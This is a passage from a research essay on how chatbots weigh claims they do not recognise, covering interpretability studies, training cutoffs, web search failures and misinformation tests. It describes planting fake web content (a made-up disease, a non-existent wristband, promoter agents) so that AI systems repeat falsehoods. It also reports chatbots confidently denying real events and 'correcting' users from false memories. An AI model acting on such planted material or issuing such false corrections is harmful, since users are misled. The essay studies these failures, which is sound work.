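| 1% | 0.05% | 0.8% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 46% | 50% |
| 80% | 17% | 77% | 80% |

If the odds start even, not recognising the famous thing lowers the probability that it is real to 5%, because the likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. For the obscure thing, the ratio is 0.8/0.95, or about 0.84, so the probability falls only to 46%. A model that denied every such obscure thing would be wrong nearly half the time. The probability for the new phone doesn't change.

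The bottom row may be closest to ordinary conversation, because what users take for granted is usually true, though probably less often when the name is unfamiliar. With a starting probability of 80%, even the famous thing still has a 17% chance of being real. To bring that down to 5%, r would have to be almost 99%.

The exact value of f matters less here. If the odds start even, raising f from 0.05 to 0.3 increases the probability that the famous thing is real only from 5% to about 7%. For the obscure thing, the probability ends up at 53%, so not recognising it becomes slight evidence that it is real, because invented names would then seem familiar more often than real ones. This could happen if the invented names combine common words, as many in PhantomBench do, while the real ones are unusual.

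But f matters a great deal when a name *does* seem familiar, because the likelihood ratio is then r/f. For the obscure thing, that ratio is 4 when f is 0.05 and 0.67 when f is 0.3, so familiarity goes from fairly good evidence of existence to weak evidence against it. False reports can also make an untrue claim familiar. Pedersen and Kallestrup mention that *Der Spiegel* published an obituary of the elder George Bush online in December 2012, when he was still alive.

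### What counts as "this kind"

A developer can estimate r by asking a model about a list of real things and counting how many it recognises. But such lists mostly cover well-documented things, so the estimate will be too high for less documented ones. The estimate also depends on how the developer asks, since the results of Calderon and colleagues suggest that r may be higher when a model reasons before answering.

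In conversation, the model has to make its own estimate. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* connects this kind of judgement to self-knowledge. It cites the linguist Benoît de Cornulier's definition of "knowing whether", by which John knows whether something happened if he would know about it had it happened, and he knows this about himself. A model may recognise nearly every large war and still not know this about itself. How well models can estimate their own r has to be tested by experiment.

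Even a good estimate of r applies only to a particular kind of thing, and the same thing can belong to many kinds. Suppose a user asks about a drug the model doesn't recognise. The model might recognise 95% of the drugs that pharmacies commonly sell, 40% of those in early trials and 5% of those that companies have named since its cutoff. With f at 0.05 and even prior odds, the chance that the drug is real is 5%, 39% or 50%, depending on which group the model places it in. Statisticians call this the *reference class problem*, which has no general solution.

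The wording of the question can narrow down which group of drugs is relevant. "My pharmacist gave me" suggests one group, and "a company just announced" suggests another. When the wording doesn't make the group clear, the model should consider several instead of picking one.

When a model doesn't recognise an event, the event may be invented or may have happened after the model's training cutoff. Suppose someone mentions a major earthquake without saying when it happened. Before checking whether the model recognises it, there is a 50% chance that it is invented, a 25% chance that it is real and happened before the cutoff, and a 25% chance that it is real and happened afterwards. Suppose also that the model would recognise 95% of real major earthquakes from before the cutoff and 5% of later or invented ones. If it doesn't recognise this one, the chance that the earthquake is invented rises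 to 66%, the chance that it is real and happened after the cutoff rises to 33%, and the chance that it is real and happened before the cutoff falls below 2%.

So the model's failure to recognise the earthquake is good evidence that it is recent, if real, but much weaker evidence that it never happened. If the model assumed no time had passed since its cutoff, it would leave recent earthquakes out of its estimate and put the chance that this one is real at just 5%.

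### When the claim itself is hard to believe

If r equals f, not recognising a claim about events after the training cutoff leaves its probability unchanged, and that probability may be very low. Even someone with perfect knowledge of earlier events would have thought it unlikely that US forces would capture Venezuela's president in a particular week. So ChatGPT had some reason to doubt the report that they had captured Nicolás Maduro, apart from finding no record of it.

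David Hume proposed a way to weigh such reports in "Of Miracles", a chapter of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). The listener should compare how unlikely the event is with how unlikely it is that the person reporting it is lying or mistaken, and reject whichever is less likely. Hume gives the example of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost. The prince was wrong, but Hume thought he "reasoned justly" in needing very strong testimony, because nothing in his experience resembled water turning solid.

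Hume qualifies this in a note. People in Sumatra had always seen liquid water in their own climate, so a frozen river there would be extraordinary. But they had never seen water during a Russian winter, so they couldn't be sure what it would do. Similarly, a model's training data may suggest that a reported event after its cutoff is unlikely, but the data contains no observations from that period.

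Hume's comparison can be expressed as odds, with the user's question as the testimony. Suppose an event had a one in 1,000 chance of happening since the cutoff. If it happened, one in 10,000 questions to the chatbot mentions it, and if it didn't, one in 100 million does. A question about the event is 10,000 times more likely if the event happened, so receiving one raises the event's probability from 0.1% to about 91%. These numbers are also invented, but they show how a question can outweigh a very low starting probability when few people would ask it if the event hadn't happened.

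Hoaxes weaken this evidence, and so do questions from people testing the chatbot. If a rumour leads one question in a million to mention the event even though it never happened, the probability reaches only about 9%. A model rarely knows these rates, so it may be unable to say whether a startling claim is likely.

Real news is also sometimes extraordinary. If 1,000 unrelated events each have a one in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year, the chance that at least one happens is about 63%. A model that dismissed each event as too unlikely would be right about nearly all of them, but people mostly ask about the ones that happen. True news can also look unlikely because it resembles an old falsehood, as in Willison's example of Trump's presidency.

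Hume distinguished extraordinary events, such as frost to someone from a hot country, from events that contradict all experience in the same circumstances. A model should allow for many surprising elections, wars and product launches after its cutoff. It has much less reason to allow for a perpetual-motion machine, because the evidence against one doesn't depend on the date. If a user says a company began selling one last week, the model can accept that the company may exist and still deny that its machine works.

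## Whether a model can tell what it knows

When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and said it couldn't find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". The model must have processed the two names differently before it produced the first word of either reply. A difference like that could help a model judge how much weight to give its failure to recognise a name, but only if the difference accurately reflects what the model knows and the model's answers depend on it.

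### Features for known and unknown names

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which it updates over many layers. Researchers can break these lists down into *features*, patterns that tend to appear when the text involves a particular thing or idea. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that track whether a model recognises a name. They studied the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 and repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

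The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an open database, and had the models complete facts about them, such as who directed a film. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. They then examined the model's internal state at the end of each name and picked the features that best separated the two groups across all four types.

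Gemma 2 2B has a known-entity feature that is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and an unknown-entity feature that is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The unknown-entity features were also active more often, and the known-entity features less often, on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff.

Ferrando and colleagues then boosted these features, a technique called *steering*. When they boosted the unknown-entity feature, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and in one example it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. When they boosted the known-entity feature, the model made up an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the other two models.

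This might work through parts of the model called attention heads, which fetch facts about a name from earlier in the text. When the researchers boosted the unknown-entity feature, these heads drew less on the name, even for entities the model knew.

### Declining by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which Anthropic published on its Transformer Circuits Thread, traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper starts from the premise that a model guesses unless later training teaches it not to. When the researchers removed the chat format, Haiku completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "pickleball".

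The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question. A name activates "unknown name" features by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" group. If the model recognises the name, features for known entities and known answers suppress both groups, and the model answers. Nothing suppressed either group for Batkin, so Haiku declined to answer.

The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they boosted the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical".

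Boosting the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and most of the changes that worked had to be large compared with the features' normal values. The researchers concluded they had found only part of the mechanism.

Even a complete account of the "can't answer" features would not settle which kind of cautious reply the model gives. These features are active when the assistant lacks information, which usually leads it to withhold judgment, and also when it questions or corrects something in the user's question, which can lead to a denial. The same internal state might therefore come before either "I have no record of that festival" or "there is no such festival".

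### A familiar name with unfamiliar facts

A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer to a question about it. When the researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave a famous image-recognition paper he didn't write. Several known-answer features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined without intervention.

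*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured the gap between recognising a name and knowing facts about it in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test used famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 names of each kind. Simple measures of how concentrated a model's internal activity was separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.95 to 1.00), even in the smallest model.

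The same models were often wrong about the famous athletes. Brzezinka sampled five one-sentence answers about each athlete and counted a model as correct only if all five were right. By this standard, the four models, from smallest to largest, were correct about 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 athletes. Some of the failures came from strict marking and answers that were cut off. Under a more lenient standard, the figures were 6, 16, 24 and 33. Small models usually identified the person correctly but invented achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

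This makes an invented detail about a famous person more dangerous than an invented person. If a user asks about a made-up paper by Karpathy, his name could suppress the model's tendency to decline. A signal that predicts whether the *answer* is right would help, but it seems harder to find. The best general feature Ferrando and colleagues found for this in one small Gemma model had an AUROC of only about 0.73.

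### Whether answers depend on the signal

Later researchers have mostly confirmed that models contain a familiarity signal, but they disagree with the first studies about what it does. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) retested the two features that Ferrando and colleagues published for Gemma 2 2B. Both still separated known from unknown entities, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.75. Strong steering with the unknown-entity feature still made the model decline more questions about unknown entities, 79% compared with 33% without steering.

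But strong steering pushes the feature far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text. When Che and Li set it to a high value within the normal range, the model declined only 1.5 percentage points more often, which could be due to chance. This suggests that the feature tracks unfamiliarity but does little by itself to make the model decline.

A second test used things that have a common name and a rare one, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free*, also called "BFP4F". The model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when the question used the common name. Copying the model's whole internal state at the end of the common name into the question with the rare name recovered nearly all of that gain, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none. A model may therefore fail to recognise something it knows because the user calls it by an unusual name.

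The signal may be spread across many features. Che and Li also took the average difference between a model's internal states for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, they took a question about a known entity and replaced its value along this difference with the value from a matching question about an unknown entity. This reproduced 89% of the usual gap in how often the model declined to answer. The opposite swap removed only 7% of the gap, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma 2 2B, the first swap reproduced 27% of the gap and the second removed 61%.

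*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple classifier reading Gemma 2 2B's internal state could perfectly separate 50 questions about invented things from 50 about real ones. But when the researchers steered the model with the average difference in internal state between the two groups, it declined to answer less often and made up more. Many of the invented names were easy to spot, such as the country of "Norlandia", so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the classifier would do on harder cases.

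A clear signal can have little effect on a model's replies, as in Brzezinka's models. Two thirds of their 2,520 answers about athletes concerned obscure or invented people, yet the models declined only twice and hedged once.

Apart from Haiku, these are all small open models. The best models in the bacteria test by Münch and colleagues evidently could answer cautiously when they lacked knowledge, and developers can train for this. But a confident reply isn't good evidence that the model recognised the name, because a model can contain a clear sign that the name is unfamiliar and still answer confidently.

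### Familiar things that don't exist

Many familiar names belong to things that aren't real. Bikini Bottom, the underwater city in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, is probably more familiar to most models than many small towns. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) separates familiarity from truth by comparing statements about fictional things with statements about newly invented ones, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

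Researchers tested 21 open models on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. First they recorded which true statements each model accepted. Then they put 100 fictional or invented statements, presented as true, before each of the true ones and asked again whether the true one was true, false or neither. They counted a retraction whenever a model no longer called a statement true.

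The models generally retracted more after reading invented statements than after reading fictional ones. For cities, after reading fictional statements, the median model retracted 27% of the true statements it had previously accepted. After reading invented ones, it retracted 51% or 53%, depending on the set of invented names. For word meanings, the figures were 34% after fictional statements and 49% or 67% after invented ones. The difference was less clear for medicines. One set of invented names imitated the letter patterns of real names and the other imitated those of fictional names, so odd spelling probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

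The models' internal states appeared much steadier than their answers. When the researchers made the same change to the labels of a classifier that reads those states, the classifier retracted less than 8% of the true statements in each subject. This fits the other evidence that a model's replies may not reflect a distinction that its internal state still contains.

Few users would type 100 invented statements before a question, although the researchers saw similar patterns with 20 and 50. Their check on familiarity is more useful for judging unfamiliar claims. It measured familiarity by the probability a model assigned to the words in each statement. On average, true statements were the most familiar, followed by false ones, then fictional ones, then invented ones. False statements about real cities and medicines seemed more familiar than statements about fictional ones. Familiarity mostly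 reflects what the training text mentions, whether or not the statement is true.

### A poor sense of the date

A model also needs to know when its training text ends so that it can judge whether it should have heard of an event. *LLMLagBench* tested this with 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, looking for dates after which a model's answers became markedly worse. The table gives four of its results.

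| Model | Cutoff given by the developer | Drops in performance | Questions declined after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |

Claude Sonnet 4 scored an average of 1.25 out of 2 on events before February 2023, when its scores first dropped, 0.93 on events between then and a second drop, and 0.05 on later events. Its failure to recognise an event from mid-2024 is therefore weaker evidence that the event didn't happen than its failure to recognise one from 2022, even though both dates are before its official cutoff.

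A model can be wrong about its own training cutoff. Grok-4 gave November 2023, about a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years earlier than the date after which its answers became worse. A model that places its cutoff too early may withhold judgement on events it knows about. Placing it too late is worse for false denials, because the model then treats events as ones it should recognise even though its training text hardly covers them. GPT-OSS-120B could wrongly deny events from early 2024 if it relied on the July 2024 cutoff given by its developer.

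The age of a model's training text matters as well as its final date. *Dated Data* (2024), as *LLMLagBench* summarises it, estimated models' *effective cutoffs* from how well they predict text from different periods. It attributed the gaps between effective and official cutoffs to outdated pages in newer web collections and to failures to remove duplicates. RedPajama-7B's training text runs to June 2023, but its estimated effective cutoff is June 2019. A model's effective cutoff probably also differs by subject, since a developer may have recent copies of news sites but much older copies of pages about medicines.

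A model also has to know today's date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking models directly for the current year and by having them continue phrases such as "In 2019 there". A model that continues with "was" treats 2019 as past, while one that continues with "is" or "will" treats it as present or future. The year at which the model switches from past to present or future forms is its implicit current year.

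In 13 models without chat training, this implicit year was on average about 10 months from the end of the training text. After chat training, a model's stated year and implicit year were both within a year of the chat training cutoff. So by default, these models treated their training period as the present.

Developers often add today's date to a chatbot's instructions. To test how much this helps, van Adrichem and colleagues gave models each year from 1900 to 2250 as the current year. A version of the small OLMo 2 1B model that they had trained with such an instruction stated the given year 94.6% of the time, but its implicit year matched only 1.7% of the time. Among larger models, Qwen3.5-9B always stated the year correctly but shifted its implicit year only 1% of the time, while Qwen3.5-27B shifted it 53% of the time.

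Most of those years are decades or centuries away from the models' training, whereas a chatbot usually has to allow for a gap of months or a few years. When OLMo 2 1B was told that it was 2029, its implicit year moved to 2029, but when it was told 2041, its implicit year moved only to 2024. The researchers also tested verb tense, not whether a model denies recent news. Still, a model that can state today's date may not use it when judging whether an event could have happened.

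### Denials from a wrong memory

Some false denials happen because a model confidently misremembers. *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, a blog post by shubhamg, describes an example from a conversation with Claude Opus 4.8 about the sitcom *Seinfeld*. In one episode, Jerry pretends not to watch the soap opera *Melrose Place* and takes a lie-detector test, while his friend George only gives him advice. The user correctly said that Jerry was hiding his taste in television. The model replied that it was George, invented a girlfriend for him called Gwen, and attributed George's best-known line to Jerry.

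Without search tools, Opus 4.8 wrongly corrected the user in 19 of 30 replies to the same badly typed message. It was wrong only once in 180 tries when the question was clear and direct, so testing only such questions would have missed the problem. Claude Opus 5 made the mistake in 2 of 30 tries with the original message, and Claude Fable 5 never did.

George is the show's habitual liar, so a story in which he takes the test fits his character better than the true one. shubhamg argues that models produce the most *fluent* version of a memory, either because people have retold it more often or because it suits the characters. When the true version was famous, models still gave it despite messy wording. Willison's example of Trump's presidency may be a similar case.

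A wrong memory doesn't always lead a model to contradict the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the wrong character in all 36 tries when asked without a hint, but never contradicted the user in 36 tries with the original message.

These figures mostly come from one question about one episode, so they can't show how common the problem is. In shubhamg's wider tests, the false corrections were all about fiction. With real people, models sometimes disputed a documented fact or demanded a source for it, although they readily stated the same fact when asked directly.

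To avoid such denials, a model would need to recognize that it recalls *Seinfeld* well but this scene poorly, and give some weight to a user who may have just watched the scene. Speaking confidently only about familiar subjects wouldn't be enough, because the show is very familiar to the model.

### Rare or invented

There is strong evidence that models can separate well-known names from others, but much less that they can separate rare names from invented ones. Ferrando and colleagues took their "unknown" entities from Wikidata, so almost all of them were presumably real. The feature that best marked these entities in Gemma 2 2B is also active on two invented ones, Wilson Brown and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". The feature seems to indicate that the model can't recall facts about an entity, whether or not the entity exists.

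In Brzezinka's tests, famous names were about as easy to separate from obscure names as from invented ones, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00 for famous versus obscure names. A low familiarity score is therefore to be expected for both obscure and invented names, though the two groups could still differ from each other. The replies in PhantomBench fit this expectation, as models declined questions about rare and invented names in similar ways.

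Galeone and colleagues had some success in telling real things from invented ones by adjusting how they steered Gemma 2 2B. The model then declined 60% of questions about plausible inventions such as the "Treaty of Valmora", up from 13%, and wrongly declined only about one of 55 questions about real things. But the obscure questions in the test included one about the capital of Nauru, a country that many reference works describe. Questions about a village festival with only one web page would be much harder.

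Better methods might detect the faint trace that a few mentions leave in a model, but there is no trace of something the training text never mentioned. If that text mentions neither a real festival nor an invented one, the model can only judge them by their names, and the names of real places, such as Vanuatu, can sound invented. The model can recognise that it knows little about a festival, but it needs other evidence to tell whether the festival is real.

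## Searching, and reading what the search returns

A web search is the usual way to get that other evidence, and it often settles a claim in seconds. But it helps only if the chatbot runs the search, doesn't read too much into an empty result, and can recognise planted pages.

### The morning of 3 January

At about 2 am on 3 January 2026, US helicopters flew over Caracas. A few hours later, President Donald Trump announced that US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro and flown him out of Venezuela. Shortly before 9 am in New York, Wired asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. It used the free, default versions, as most people do, and reported the replies in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*.

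ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and added that Maduro was still in power and that the user had probably confused real events with sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity, which advertises real-time answers, replied that the premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records" and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". Claude balked at first, then searched the web and listed ten sources. Gemini confirmed the attack and cited 15 sources.

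The event was real, and the evidence was already online when ChatGPT and Perplexity challenged the question's premise. Their response would have been a good one if the event had been invented. An Associated Press story by Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) is timestamped 8:35 am on Fortune's site, and Claude and Gemini evidently found plenty of other stories.

### Old knowledge or a skipped search

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because this version of ChatGPT had a training cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR, concluding that the fault lay in how ChatGPT decides when to search. On 5 January, its researchers put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model on newer data in two days.

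Searching is expensive and slows replies, so chat platforms use automated systems to predict from a question's wording and context whether it needs a search. The companies don't disclose how these systems work. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which apparently led it to use less computing power on the answer. Questions about startling news are probably hard to route correctly because they can look like tricks.

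The repeat test doesn't show what ChatGPT did on the morning of the raid, because two days later there was far more coverage to find and OpenAI may have intervened. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the AI critic Gary Marcus found the problem gone within a couple of hours and suspected a patch. But the cutoff was the same throughout, so it can't explain why the answer changed.

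Searching isn't always enough. In another test, reported on 5 January, the Indian news site Republic World (2026) found that ChatGPT turned up reports of the capture but treated them as speculative, while Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture.

CJR also objects to the phrase "expected behavior". OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask", and Perplexity promises content from the web in real time. Users can't see or control the signals that trigger a search, so CJR thinks it unfair to expect them to remember that a chatbot's information may be out of date, and it calls the failure a product defect. That seems right, because someone asking about the morning's news had no reason to predict the failure, even if an engineer might have.

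A partial remedy would be to make a chatbot search before it denies any event that could have happened since its training cutoff. Few replies contain such a denial, so the rule would slow down few of them.

### Same-day news with search switched on

A much larger test followed in February, in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026). Over 14 days, the researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions, in six languages, about details in BBC reports published that day. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 got about 95% right, and two others also passed 90%. GPT-5 got 85% and the older GPT-4o mini 69%. Accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61% when the researchers switched search off and, in a one-day check, by about 16 percentage points when they removed the answer options.

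Chatbots that search can therefore usually handle news a few hours old, and most of their remaining errors came from the search. In 39% of the 1,497 errors, the search found too little relevant material or none. In another 33%, it found a source on the same subject with different details. The model overrode good evidence with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs in only 8%, though ChatGPT may have done this in Republic World's test.

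Search also doesn't stop models from accepting whatever a question assumes. When Suzgun and colleagues slightly altered the facts in their questions, models that had scored 88–96% dropped to 19–70%. The most vulnerable model accepted the false details 64% of the time.

### What an empty result is worth

The rule for unrecognised names also applies to searches that find nothing. Let *s* be the chance that a search finds a report if the claim is true, and *g* the chance that it finds something that looks like a report if the claim is false. An empty result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by (1 − s) / (1 − g).

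Suppose the odds start even and g is 0.05. If US forces had captured a president yesterday, an English search would almost certainly find reports, so s might be 0.99, and an empty result would lower the probability that the claim is true to about 1%. Half an hour after the raid, s might be only 0.6, and the probability would still be about 30%. For a bus crash in an Indian village, s might be 0.3 in an English search, and the probability would be about 42%. These numbers are illustrative.

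Repeating the same search adds little, because whatever kept the report out of the results the first time will probably do so again. Searching in Hindi, or on the local newspaper's own site, could add much more.

The BBC test gives some idea of how often searches miss real things. In about 5% of all 12,600 answers, the search found too little and the answer was wrong. The share of failed searches must be higher, because a model can guess a multiple-choice answer correctly after finding nothing. Suzgun and colleagues point out that the BBC is unusually easy to find online, so searches probably miss smaller outlets more often.

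Accuracy was 79% on the Hindi questions and 89–91% on questions in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish. Part of the gap arose because BBC Hindi covers more local news, but accuracy was still lower in Hindi when the researchers compared questions on the same topic. The models wrote fluent Hindi but cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi-language news outlet. Many of the failed searches concerned village-level incidents, local administration or remarks by people English-language media rarely mention.

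Some publishers also block chatbots. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the two OpenAI models almost never cited the BBC, probably because it restricts automated access to its site. They usually found the same facts elsewhere. But if the only outlet that covered a story blocks the chatbot, the search returns nothing, even though anyone with a browser could read the article.

A search engine nearly always returns something, even when the search has failed. One question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but models found English sources that gave 10–12%. If a user had quoted the BBC's figure, a model relying on those sources might well have "corrected" it. A page on a similar topic contradicts a claim only if it covers the same place, period and group.

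A model can make the opposite mistake and give too little weight to a telling lack of confirmation. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a question about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point and set out the details. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no confirmation from the French or Ukrainian government. At least one of them would probably have said something if the story were true, so the answer should have opened with the lack of confirmation. Le Point had never published the story, which came from a video that imitated the magazine.

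### A disease with its own literature

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented the disease bixonimania to show her students how text gets from the web into a chatbot's answers. She describes her method in the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Developers draw much of their training text from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web, so she put the word where the archive would pick it up. According to Smithsonian magazine, her team began in early 2024 and published two posts on Medium and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed). She also invented a lead author and a university for him, because she thought the systems would trust a researcher at an institution more than a company.

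The clues were obvious. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". One of the preprints, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and credits its funding partly to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". It reports stronger effects in skin types Q and Z, though the real scale runs from I to VI. Its "blue light" has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which range from green to red.

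When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids to chatbots, they first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini said that too much blue light causes it.

Osmanovic Thunström presents this mainly as a lesson about training data, but the timing suggests that live search played a part. Developers usually need months to train and release a model, and these replies came at most a few months after the first posts. The preprint with the made-up people can't have caused the replies, because it appeared after them, on 6 May.

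Three researchers at an Indian medical institute then cited the hoax preprints in a paper for Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal that later retracted it, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the condition as real. The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* on 10 April 2026, nearly two years after posting it.

A model that read the whole preprint could easily have noticed the joke. One that saw only the abstract had fewer clues, because the abstract reads like any other apart from the odd skin types and wavelengths. Medical language seems to make this kind of mistake more likely. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a study by Omar and colleagues, with 3.4 million prompts and 20 models, in which existing safety filters could not reliably distinguish true claims from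 fabricated ones when both were written in familiar clinical language.

### One promoter among six agents

Other people have used the same trick to sell things. In 2026, an investigation in China found that paid services had posted many articles online promoting a smart wristband that didn't exist, and that several AI assistants then recommended it. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) cites this case as a motivation for its controlled experiment.

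The researchers wrote 540 false claims, each stating that an invented thing belongs to a larger group or category. In the main runs, six AI agents discussed a claim for ten rounds. The researchers told one agent to promote the claim and the other five to assess it. The agents exchanged messages, kept notes and searched a small simulated web, which at first contained only background pages that never mentioned the invented thing. In every round, the promoter added a supporting article to this web, and so did any other agent that had come to accept the claim. Agents could accept the claim, reject it or say they were uncertain.

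The table shows how often each model accepted the claims when asked directly, with no other information, and how often the five assessing agents accepted them after ten rounds. The second figure is averaged across three patterns of who could message whom.

| Model | Asked directly (%) | After ten rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2 | 35.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6 | 39.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 50.4 |
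| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 67.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.1 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2 | 88.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.2 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0 | 94.5 |

A model's caution without search is a poor guide to how it will treat what it finds. Qwen3 32B accepted none of the claims when asked directly and nearly all of them after reading about them. The promoter seems to have run on the same model as the other agents in these runs, so some of the difference between models may come from how well each one writes propaganda.

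Acceptance stayed high even when the researchers stopped the other agents from publishing articles. In tests with two of the smaller models, silencing the promoter after the fifth round changed acceptance by less than one percentage point, because its articles were still online and the agents still had their notes.

In a setting where agents accepted 84% of the claims, a general reminder to think independently and judge the evidence lowered this only to 80%. Adding articles that refuted the specific claim lowered it to 57%, and sending every agent a correction lowered it to 28%. The Qwen models accepted more claims about commerce (98%) than about mathematics (72%), perhaps because new products appear all the time and there is less to check them against.

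The experiment is harsher than most real searches in one respect, because no page contradicted the claim unless the researchers added one. But a search for an invented product would return roughly the same kind of results. "Uncertain" was always an option, and it would have been a suitable answer for an agent whose only evidence came from one promoter and those the promoter had persuaded.

### Before and after the fact-check

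Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, tests chatbots when a search is least likely to help, just before it publishes its own article on a viral claim. In February 2026, it began asking ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models neutral questions about these claims before publication and again afterwards. In the first five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them before publication. It doesn't report how many answers were right, so its figures don't give an error rate.

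Most of the errors were false endorsements, as expected in a test made up largely of false claims. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. But at least four errors were false denials. Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and did so again after Full Fact published its article. After the fact-check, Grok correctly said that a quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani was invented, but wrongly added that he was not the mayor of New York.

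Published corrections often helped. Every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture changed its answer after corrections were published. With a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission, Grok and one Gemini model corrected their answers, but two other Gemini models did not.

Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them. OpenAI also objected to the developer channel, and added that links to social media posts are not the same as the images themselves. These are fair objections to using the trial to rank products.

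NPR's results, from July 2026, are more encouraging. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and asked six ordinary chatbots with web access two questions about each. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, and they left the stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. NewsGuard had already written fact-checks of all 15 stories, so there was probably more to find than in Full Fact's first round. NPR also cites research by Morgan Wack, who found that chatbots make more errors when there are many dubious sources and few reliable ones.

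The language of the question can change that balance. In a NewsGuard audit of 11 AI tools, Lin and Blachez (2026) found that the tools repeated pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English, because Chinese state content dominates the Mandarin web. Search can also lead chatbots to give false answers to questions they would otherwise have declined. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports an earlier audit in which chatbots declined 31% of questions in August 2024 but none a year later, after they had begun to search the web for news. Over the same period, the share of answers with false claims rose from 18% to 35%.

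### Questions to ask of the results

A model could avoid many of these errors by asking a few questions before it relied on what a search returned:

1. Where did each page get its information, and do they all trace back to one source?
2. How many independent origins does that leave?
3. When did the event supposedly happen, and when did someone write each page?
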